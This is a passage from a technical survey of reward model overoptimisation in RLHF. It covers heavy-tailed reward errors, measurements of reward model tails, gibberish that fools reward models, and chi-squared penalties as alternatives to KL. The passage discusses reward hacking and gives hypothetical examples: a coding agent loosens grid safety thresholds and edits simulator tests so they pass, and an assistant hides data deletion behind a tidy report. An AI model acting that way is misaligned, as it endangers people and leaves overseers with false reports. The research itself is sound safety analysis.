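The refined bound is between 71 and 72 for every $\varepsilon$ tested, while the true average value of the chosen direction was 0.18 at $\varepsilon = 1/20$ and 0.009 at $\varepsilon = 1/400$. A classical bound that ignores how the selector works gives 832, so the refinement is a real improvement. But the refined bound hardly changes when the influence of the data falls by a factor of 20, so nearly all of it must come from constants. Such bounds show how the danger grows as the tail gets heavier and the number of candidates increases, but developers can't use them to work out how much optimisation a particular dataset will support.

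### Why comparisons barely constrain extreme scores

All of this takes the tail of the errors as given. Preference data do little to control it, because the Bradley-Terry probability saturates at large gaps. Near a true preference probability $P$, a small error in the predicted probability translates into a score error of about

$$\text{error in the score gap} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{error in the probability}}{P(1-P)}$$

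Sun and colleagues derive a bound of this form for neural reward models. Suppose a reward model's predicted probabilities are accurate to within 0.001. If two answers are evenly matched, the model's estimate of the reward gap between them is accurate to within 0.004 points. If the true gap is 5 points, the error can be about 0.15 points. If the true gap is 10 points, any estimate from 6.9 points upwards, however large, meets the same 0.001 tolerance.

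Fitting tends to favour the high end of that range. When the better answer wins its only comparison, the loss $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ keeps falling as the gap grows. If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further. The comparisons don't limit this growth, so the scale of the scores depends on details such as the number of updates and the weight decay.

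Annotators' mistakes can make preference data more informative. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, whereas comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal the size of the gaps between them, because people err more often when two options are close. Learning the gaps this way requires infinitely many comparisons of each pair and noise of exactly the assumed form. The labels in the original gold-model experiments were error-free, so the proxies received no information about the size of any gap, however much data they had.

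A ranking of responses can't determine how heavy the tail of their scores is. The power transformation that Zhang and colleagues used in their training experiment preserves every ranking, so it doesn't change accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model. But with power $\kappa$ it turns a sub-Gaussian score into a sub-Weibull one with parameter $\theta = 2/\kappa$. Cubing is enough to make a Gaussian score heavy-tailed, with $\theta = 2/3$.

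A reward model that only gets the order of answers right is enough for best-of-n, but not for KL-penalised training with a fixed penalty weight. Sun and colleagues argue that the right order is all a reward model needs, because a monotonic transformation doesn't affect the results of optimisation. Cubing the scores is one such transformation, and best-of-n picks the same answer before and after it. In KL-penalised training with $\beta = 1$, however, tilting favours an answer that scores 3 over one that scores 2 by a factor of 2.7. After cubing, the scores are 27 and 8, and the factor is about 180 million. Two reward models that agree on every comparison can therefore lead to very different policies.

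Saturation mainly hides how much better a truly better answer is. A few comparisons with ordinary answers would still expose a mediocre answer with an absurdly high score, because the reward model would predict a certain win while annotators split about evenly. But the dataset may not contain any such answers. A dataset of 300,000 comparisons contains at most 600,000 responses. If one in 10 million of the base policy's answers exploits a particular flaw in the reward model, there is a 94% chance that the dataset contains no example of it.

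Collecting comparisons during training improves coverage, because the policy's new answers enter the dataset as it changes. But collecting them this way can also make saturation worse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, note that many methods compare each new answer with one from the base policy. Once the policy has improved, its answers win almost every time, even when they are far from the best available, so the comparisons reveal little about how to improve further. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. For a range of 10 points, the factor $1/(P(1-P))$ is about 22,000.

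They fix this by periodically replacing the comparison partner with a recent version of the policy, so that the two answers stay close in quality. They prove that, with this change and a bonus for exploring answers that might win, the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the range.

People judge pairs of answers less reliably when the answers are close in quality. In an example from Sun and colleagues, annotators label 67% of random pairs correctly when rewards have a variance of 1, and 84% when the variance is 10. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. This is sensible advice for learning the order of ordinary answers from few labels, but not for learning how far apart the best answers are. Based on their own bound on score errors, they also recommend pairs that are relatively close in reward.

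## Whether the reward models in use have heavy tails

Preference data hardly constrain extreme scores, so we can only learn how heavy the tails of real reward models are by measuring them. In most tests so far, the tails have looked light on ordinary text. But these tests usually measure the score rather than its error, and their samples contain almost no very rare answers.

### How a tail is measured and misjudged

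The simplest tool is the quantile plot, or Q-Q plot. The researcher sorts the scores and plots each one against the reference distribution's value at the same rank. A straight line means the two distributions have the same shape, and an upward curve at the right-hand end means the scores have the heavier tail. A tail heavier than a Gaussian's can still be light, so the exponential distribution is a more useful reference. If the scores are heavy-tailed, the slope of the plot against an exponential keeps rising without limit, but in a finite sample only the last few points can show this.

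The Hill estimator reduces the tail to a number. It averages the logarithms of the $k$ largest scores relative to the next one down:

$$H_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{U_{(i)}}{U_{(k+1)}}$$

As $k$ shrinks, the estimate settles at $1/a$ for a power law $x^{-a}$ and drifts towards zero for thinner tails, so analysts plot it against $k$ and look for a flat stretch. The table gives the estimate for known distributions with unlimited data.

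| Distribution | Hill estimate, top 1% | Hill estimate, top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (light) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian with 10 added to every score (light) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exponential (light) | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Power law with exponent 5 (heavy) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weibull with exponent ½ (heavy) | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The power law and the exponential are almost indistinguishable in the top 1% of scores. Telling them apart requires looking at the top 0.1%. In a sample of 30,000, that is 30 scores, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. The estimate also depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 points to every score cuts the Gaussian estimate by nearly a factor of five.

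A more general method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter $\xi$ is positive for power laws, zero for exponential-like tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that this method can give false positives and proposes checking, among other things, that the distribution fits and that $\xi$ stays stable as the threshold moves. The standard error is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ scores above the threshold, so with the top 1% of 16,000 scores, an estimate within about 0.15 of zero can't be reliably distinguished from zero. The method can also give false negatives, because the Weibull tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ is heavy enough to defeat a KL penalty but its $\xi$ is zero in the limit.

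No estimator can correct for answers missing from the sample. If 16,000 answers include no example of some exploit, the exploit could still occur as often as once in about 5,300 answers, at 95% confidence. Suppose one answer in 100,000 exploits a flaw that adds 1,000 points to its score, and all other scores are Gaussian. The sample then has an 85% chance of containing no exploit. If it contains none, every test will indicate a Gaussian tail. Yet a policy that used the exploit in 1% of its answers would raise its average score by 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.06 nats.

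### The tests of 2024

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both had performed reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but are now old.

On 30,000 random strings, each 1,024 tokens long, the Pythia scores looked approximately normal. The Starling scores had a slight right skew and a tail heavier than a Gaussian's. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 in one part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. An estimate of 0.20 is consistent with either a light tail or a power law with exponent 5.

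The 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat gave a clearer result. Starling's scores for them were skewed to the low side, the plot against an exponential bent downwards, and the Hill estimate never stabilized, all of which suggest a light tail. However, each text was at most 133 tokens long and began with five random tokens, so the sample doesn't represent answers to real prompts very well.

The search for high-scoring strings was meant to reach further into Starling's tail than sampling can. But using its best string for 1% of answers would raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats from the base policy. A policy with the same KL divergence could raise the average far more by giving only answers that score in the top one in 630,000 under the base policy. If the base policy's scores are normally distributed, the gain would be nearly 5 standard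 deviations.

The search therefore found nothing worth exploiting. It covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out a tail heavy enough to cause trouble.

In an appendix, they tested an error known to be heavy-tailed. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO, treated a reward model's score as the gold reward, and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion.

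This flaw was unusually easy to find because each additional "the" raised the reward, so the policy could learn to exploit it in small steps. Text full of one word is also very different from what the base policy writes. The run therefore looks more like a case of reward and KL growing together than like Theorem 1, where the policy barely changes. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

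### Newer measurements on ordinary text

Later work mostly agrees that scores on ordinary text have light upper tails, although few of these studies set out to test the question. Zhang and colleagues write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which is why they had to create heavy tails artificially for their training experiment. (Their introduction nevertheless cites Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward-model scores, which is close to the opposite of what that paper found.)

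*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) studies Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much stronger reward model than Starling. The researchers used it to score a small Llama model's answers to competition mathematics problems, then fitted a Gaussian curve to the top 20% of scores in each case. The full distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20% followed the Gaussian curve in all nine cases of the broader check. The paper overstates this result as strict validation of its assumption that the tails are Gaussian. Nearly all of the top 20% lies below the top 1%, so a good fit there is compatible with almost any tail shape at the one-in-a-million level.

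*BEACON* (2025), which uses a Nemotron reward model to decide when to stop sampling, found roughly normal scores for both correct and incorrect answers. Some questions had outliers, but these were low scores, where errors do little harm. The gold scores in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* were also skewed low on each of four prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so no sampling was needed. All ten distributions were skewed to the high side, with skewness between 0.07 and 1.76, compared with 0 for a Gaussian and 2 for an exponential.

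In one reward model with 2 billion parameters, the highest-scoring of about 256,000 tokens was about 7 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of that many draws would typically be 4.6 standard deviations above the mean for a Gaussian distribution and about 12 for an exponential one. By this rough comparison, the tail is heavier than Gaussian but lighter than exponential. However, the comparison weights all tokens equally, and many are word fragments or bits of code that a chat model would almost never answer with. Weighting the tokens by their probability under a base policy could change the result in either direction.

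Christian and colleagues also found that most of the models gave more common words higher scores, and that correcting for the words' positivity only partly removed this effect. If a reward model overrates words that the base policy already uses often, a policy can exploit the error with little KL divergence from the base policy.

### The tail of the score and the tail of the error

The top-scoring token in the 2-billion-parameter model was "LOVE", and "HOPE" and "wonder" scored nearly as high. These are sensible answers to the question, so at least part of the long upper tail reflects quality rather than error.

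Problems with checkable answers let researchers separate gold reward from error. If every wrong answer has the same gold reward, differences between the scores of wrong answers are entirely error. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but in most settings the scores of incorrect answers varied more, so Yano and colleagues infer that incorrect answers may dominate the upper tail.

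This can happen without any heavy tail. Suppose scores are Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. If the two kinds are equally common, 64% of answers scoring above 2 are correct, but only 26% of those above 4 and 1% of those above 6. A developer who tested only for heavy tails would miss this problem.

Conversely, a light-tailed score can hide a heavy-tailed error if a very low gold reward cancels it. Kwa and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely, which seems reasonable for chat answers. But suppose a coding assistant very occasionally deletes a company's data, and the gold reward for this is minus a million. If the reward model receives only a tidy report and gives it an ordinary score, the error is about a million points, and no plot of the scores would reveal it.

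### What optimisation finds

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on ordinary text. Its method, TOMPA, searches for nonsense text that a reward model scores highly. One target was the Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 and whose scores had looked Gaussian on mathematics problems. Reference answers by GPT-5 averaged about 17, while the nonsense averaged 34 in one version of the test and 44 in another. Nearly every nonsense example scored higher than the reference answer to its prompt. A related reward model built on Qwen failed in a similar way.

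Random nonsense scored about -3 on average, well below the reference answers. The high scores therefore don't come from a general tendency to score unfamiliar text highly, and a test like the one with 30,000 random strings would almost certainly have missed the problem. The 2024 search also found nothing comparable in Starling. This could be because Starling is a different model or the newer search is stronger, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

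The scores for nonsense text are abnormal, but they are only in the tens, far below the 10,000 in the power-law examples. With $\beta = 1$, an exploit with a 26-point advantage makes up half of the tilted policy's answers only if the base policy produces it at least once in about 200 billion answers. With $\beta = 0.02$, once in about $10^{565}$ answers is enough. An ordinary chat model would surely write such text very rarely, but how rarely is unknown. Zhang, Huo and colleagues used no KL penalty in their search, so their results show which text the reward model scores highly, not what a penalised policy would produce.

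In a related experiment with a KL penalty, Zhang and colleagues found that the Skywork reward model's scores developed an upper tail heavier than a normal distribution's as the policy learned to exploit the model. They measured this with the empirical moment generating function, which grew faster than it would for a normal distribution. An exponential distribution would pass the same test without being heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so the result doesn't establish that the scores are.

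This is the tail under a policy being optimised, whereas the theorems about the KL penalty concern the tail under the base policy, which can be very different. If a trained policy exploits a flaw in 5% of its answers, its scores have an obvious bulge at the high end, even if the base policy exploited the flaw too rarely for anyone to notice.

The tail under the trained policy matters more if developers use that policy as the base for another round of training. Raising the exploit's share from 5% to 50% then requires a KL divergence of only 0.8 nats, whereas reaching 50% from one in a trillion requires about 13. A test on the original model would no longer describe the tail that the penalty has to control, so developers would need to repeat the measurement each round.

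### Whether future rewards will have heavier tails

Kwa and colleagues don't find their own measurements very reassuring. Heavy-tailed distributions are common in the world, so they expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors even if today's reward models don't. Their example is the profit of a stock-trading agent. A reward model for chat answers imitates human judgements of text, which rarely warrant enormous scores, whereas profits, sales or audience numbers can vary by many orders of magnitude.

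True quality, however, may be just as heavy-tailed in such settings. A few investments, drugs or inventions account for much of the total benefit, so an enormous reward might reflect an enormous success. The theorems about the KL penalty don't settle that case, and nearly any result is possible without further assumptions.

There are some reasons to expect the error to have a heavier tail than the true reward. Goodhart's law often applies in ordinary life, where measures stay useful largely because people notice the problem and revise them. Reinforcement learning agents that exploit flawed rewards often reach very high scores. Error may also have a higher ceiling than success. For example, the money in a market limits real trading profits, but a bug in a trading simulator could credit the agent with any number the computer can store. Even if the tails are equally heavy, the result depends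 on how good the most overrated outcomes are, and there is little reason to expect an outcome overrated by trillions of points to be good.

The argument is weaker for a reward model that is as capable as the policy and that developers keep updating with new data, because its errors might stay smaller than the real differences in quality. No one has settled the question by measuring a reward based on open-ended outcomes. The answer probably varies between rewards, since profit in a simulator and a doctor's rating of an answer are very different.

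Pass-or-fail rewards avoid heavy tails. If a program earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 otherwise, the error can't exceed 1. The reward can still be wrong, because some programs pass without solving the problem. Tilting multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so the ratio of real solutions to false ones stays the same as under the base policy. If the base policy solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and cheats in 1%, about 97% of passing programs are real solutions. If it solves a hard problem in 0.01% of attempts and cheats in 1%, about 99% of passing programs are false.

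### Catastrophe with a bounded reward

Marklund and colleagues give a more general argument that bounded rewards can be dangerous. In their model, the harm comes from an agent that knows its environment very well and pursues a proxy containing too little information about what people want. The gold reward of every outcome lies between -1 and 1, so a heavy tail in the gold reward can't be the cause.

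Their example is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be less likely to cause this because it would struggle to get a change accepted.

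Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. One is the best policy that uses no information about the environment or about people's preferences, which is useless but harmless. The other is a capable agent that optimises a reward unrelated to the true one, which they expect to do far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $s$ between the two. Avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least this much information about the gold reward:

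$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(s)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(w)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(s)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $s$, and $w$ is slightly above the average gold reward from optimising an unrelated objective. The quantity $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $p$ is small, most safe outcomes are impossible, so the proxy has to identify about $1/p$ safe outcomes to ensure that they include an attainable one.

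With $s = 0.5$, $w = 0.001$ and $p$ of one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so a reward model would need at least 4 million comparisons. With $p$ of one in a billion, it would need 4 billion.

The main weakness is the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that share a reward, so that $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. If a capable agent could reach some cluster 1% of the time, the bound would fall to about 400 bits, which would be no obstacle.

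They argue that generalisation won't help this much for a coding agent, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. At the extreme, the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a cluster is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. That is a strong assumption, since a broad category such as "the grid keeps running safely" seems much easier to reach than any exact sequence of events within it. The theorem shows how catastrophe can arise without extreme scores, but the likelihood of catastrophe depends on how well reward models generalise.

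A KL penalty helps in this model. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many policies and outcomes and some harmless policies are better than others, a suitable proxy and penalty weight can beat the harmless baseline, even if the proxy contains very little information. The penalty works by limiting how much the agent can use its knowledge of the environment, so it also limits how much good the agent can do.

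## Penalties that charge more for rare, large departures from the base model

A KL penalty is small for a rare exploit because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The obvious remedy is to penalize the ratio itself, or a power of it, as the chi-squared and Rényi divergences do.

### Two other ways to measure distance

Let $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of new to old probability. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of this ratio under the base policy:

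$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\rho - 1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho] - 1$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\rho^{\alpha - 1}\big]$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, for $\alpha$ above 1, approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ falls to 1 and never decreases as $\alpha$ rises, so it is never smaller than the KL divergence. It equals $\log(1 + \chi^2)$ at order 2. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's.

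If a policy drops half of the base policy's answers and doubles the probability of the rest, its chi-squared divergence is 1, and its KL and Rényi divergences are all 0.69 nats. The measures give very different values when a few answers have far larger probability ratios to the base policy than the others. The table uses the power-law reward from the earlier worked example, in which $\Pr(U > u) = u^{-3}$.

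| What the policy does | Proxy gain | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 10,000 once in 1,000 answers | 15 | 0.02 nats | 13.8 nats | $10^6$ |
| Scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 answers | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 18.4 nats | $10^8$ |
| Scores above 10,000 every time | 15,000 | 27.6 nats | 27.6 nats | $10^{12}$ |

When a policy raises the probability of an exploit from $q$ to a much larger $f$, the chi-squared divergence is about $f^2/q$. In the top row, this is $(10^{-3})^2/10^{-12}$, or a million. Making the exploit rarer and more extreme, as in the middle row, cuts the KL divergence by a factor of about 70 but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by 100.

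### A ceiling that needs only a finite variance

The average of $\rho - 1$ under the base policy is zero, so the proxy gain is a covariance, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\rho - 1)(U - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U])\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(U)}$$

This argument uses only the variance of $U$, not its exponential moments. The power-law reward has a variance of 0.75, so the argument shows that a gain of 15 points requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The policy that achieves this gain with the least divergence needs about 660. No choice of threshold achieves the gain with a chi-squared divergence near zero, although this is possible with KL divergence.

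The ceiling on the proxy gain also limits the penalised objective. Subtracting $\beta\chi^2$ from the gain leaves at most $\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U)} - \beta\chi^2$, which is never more than $\mathrm{Var}(U)/(4\beta)$. For the power law, this limit is 0.19 points at $\beta = 1$, whereas the KL-penalised objective has no upper limit at any $\beta$.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty has the ratio

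$$\rho(y) = 1 + \frac{U(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]}{2\beta}$$

as long as this is never negative. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. With $\beta = 1$, the policy makes scores above 10,000 about 7,500 times as likely as before, which still means fewer than one in 100 million answers.

This penalty also fails if the reward's tail is heavy enough. If the tail falls like $x^{-a}$, gaining $c$ points from scores near $t$ requires a chi-squared divergence of roughly $c^2\,t^{a-2}$. When $a$ is below 2, and the variance is therefore infinite, this divergence shrinks as $t$ rises. Higher Rényi orders can work for heavier tails. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on $D_\alpha$ bounds the proxy reward whenever $U$ has a finite absolute moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$. The required moment is 2 for order 2 and 4/3 for order 4. It goes to infinity as $\alpha$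 approaches 1, which is consistent with KL failing on Weibull tails even though all their moments are finite.

### From correlation to a guarantee for gold reward

A limit on the proxy gain does not determine how much of that gain carries over to the gold reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) resolves this using only the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the base policy.

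Let $u$ and $v$ be the proxy and gold rewards in standardised units, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let $r > 0$ be their correlation. The difference $u - rv$ then has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz bound to it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] \;\le\; \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

and rearranging gives a floor under the gold gain:

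$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\Big)$$

The errors may be heavy-tailed as long as the variances are finite, and may depend on quality in any way that keeps the correlation at $r$.

Suppose a policy has a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations. If $r$ is 0.9, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.44 and the gold gain is at least $(0.8 - 0.44)/0.9$, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If $r$ is 0.5, the square root is 0.87 and the lower bound is -0.13, which no longer rules out a drop in gold reward. At $r = 0.5$, even the largest proxy gain possible at this divergence, 1 standard deviation, would guarantee a gold gain of only 0.27.

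Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. If the lower bound on a policy's improvement in true reward over the base policy is positive, the policy can't be reward hacking. They therefore propose maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda$ equal to $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the proxy scores, so the penalty is weaker when the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward is higher.

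The floor allows for the most harmful way of moving a given distance, and the best policy under a chi-squared penalty does better than that. Its ratio has the form $\rho = 1 + cu$, so its gold gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(1 + cu)\,v\big] = c\,r$$

exactly, at a chi-squared divergence of $c^2$. At a divergence of 1, the gold gain is 0.9 standard deviations for $r = 0.9$ and 0.5 for $r = 0.5$. A positive correlation under the base policy now guarantees more than the first small step. The formula holds until $1 + cu$ would become negative for the lowest-scoring answers, at which point the policy drops them.

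In Gans's example with three answers, the worst answer has the highest reward, and the correlation is 0.88. As a chi-squared penalty weakens, average acceptability rises steadily from 0.743 to a peak of 0.878, compared with a peak of 0.86 under exponential tilting. The chi-squared peak occurs when the second answer's probability reaches zero. Weakening the penalty further moves probability from the best answer to the worst, and acceptability ends at 0.4 as before. The chi-squared penalty makes the safe range easier to describe, but a developer can still weaken the penalty too far.

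Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the floor is sometimes useless. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy has a floor above zero. In these cases, some of the variation in scores comes from differences between starting situations, which the policy can't choose. A correlation measured across a whole dataset of prompts can similarly look more useful than it is.

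A rare exploit can also distort the estimate of $r$. Suppose, as before, that one answer in 100,000 triggers a flaw worth 1,000 points and that all other scores have a standard deviation of 1. The true variance is about 11, but a sample of 16,000 answers will probably not include the exploit, so its variance will be about 1. If the correlation in the sample is 0.9, the true correlation is about 0.27. A policy that uses the exploit in 1% of its answers has a chi-squared divergence of about 10 and a proxy gain of 10 points. The formula would then predict a gold gain of more than 9 standard deviations from the sample's figures. A careful developer might notice the mistake, because Cauchy-Schwarz limits any gain at that divergence to 3.2 standard deviations.

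### What happened in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on a chat model, three simulators (road traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing) and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

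The chat model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained against a 70-million-parameter proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. The base policy scored 16.37, and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. With the best coefficient for each, the policy trained with the KL penalty scored 16.81 and the one trained with the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. These are medians of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from having a penalty, and the choice between the two made a small and uncertain difference. The chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters because the researchers picked the best coefficient using the gold reward.

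In the other environments, a policy acts many times, so the researchers could penalise either the change in its actions or the change in its occupancy measure, which describes the situations it reaches. The choice matters in the insulin task, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. The table gives true reward on this task in thousands, where higher is better.

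| Penalty | On actions | On states and actions reached |
|---|---|---|
| KL | -73.4 | -48.9 |
| Chi-squared | -74.8 | -47.6 |

The base policy scored -72.6, so neither penalty on actions helped. The choice of what to penalize mattered far more than the choice of divergence. In the pandemic simulator, the best result with a KL penalty was slightly better than the best with chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in general, for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared.

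Treating a chat model's whole answer as a single action avoids this problem. A KL penalty gives the same result whether it is applied to answers or tokens, because the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the answer. Chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratios themselves, which multiply. If every token in a 200-token answer is 10% more likely than before, the whole answer is about 190 million times as likely. Summing chi-squared divergences over tokens therefore doesn't give the chi-squared divergence between answers, which is what the guarantees above apply to.

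### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a chi-squared penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho$, with

$$\beta\,(\rho + \log \rho)$$

and clips extreme differences between the two answers in a pair. This corresponds to penalising half the chi-squared divergence, as defined above, plus the KL divergence. The KL term is there for a technical reason. A pure chi-squared penalty can set an answer's probability to zero, and the reward can't then be recovered from the ratio.

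If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under this mixed penalty makes no answer more than roughly $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the base model. With KL alone, the limit is roughly $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is roughly 21 with the mixed penalty and 485 million with KL alone.

The case for the method rests on coverage, meaning how well comparisons drawn from the base policy represent the answers another policy would give. Huang and colleagues measure it by $C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho]$, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the base policy's answers. By Cauchy-Schwarz, its average error on the answers of $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. An error of 0.1 can thus grow to 0.2 when $C^\pi$ is 4. With a penalty of $\beta C^\pi$, the error that remains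 uncovered is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} - \beta C^\pi \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

however far the policy moves. A KL penalty can't do the same job, because $C^\pi$ can be enormous when the KL divergence is tiny.

Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee for a finite dataset. With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the learned policy falls short of a chosen comparison policy $\pi'$ by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}$. The data only have to cover $\pi'$, whereas guarantees for DPO require data that cover every policy it might learn. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, and its bound includes a constant that grows like $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the reward range. This constant is already about 22,000 for a range of 5 points. The theorem therefore addresses errors caused by limited data rather than heavy tails. It also assumes the Bradley-Terry model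 of preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be arbitrary, for instance cyclic, no algorithm can offer a guarantee based on the coverage of one policy.

### An example where KL does worse

The paper's argument against KL uses a problem with four possible answers. The base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and otherwise gives a worthless answer. The learner is told that one of the rare answers is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which.

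With $n = 1{,}000$, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner then has to guess. The table gives the results for a reward model that guesses wrong, calculated from the two optimal policies.

| Penalty | Probability of the bad rare answer at $\beta = 0.05$ | Gold reward at $\beta = 0.05$ | Gold reward at the best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.470 |
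| Chi-squared and KL | 0.5% | 0.497 | 0.497 |

The base policy's gold reward is 0.25. With the KL penalty, the trained policy puts nearly all its probability on an answer that no annotator saw, whereas the mixed penalty leaves that answer only about ten times as likely as it is under the base policy.

KL still does fairly well in this problem at its best penalty weight, $\beta \approx 0.145$. Huang and colleagues prove that it fails here when $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$, or about 0.07 for 1,000 comparisons, and they use a more elaborate construction to extend the lower bound to every $\beta$. For the simple problem, it is fairer to conclude that KL has a narrower range of good settings and a larger loss even within that range.

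They also compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates below are averages of three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
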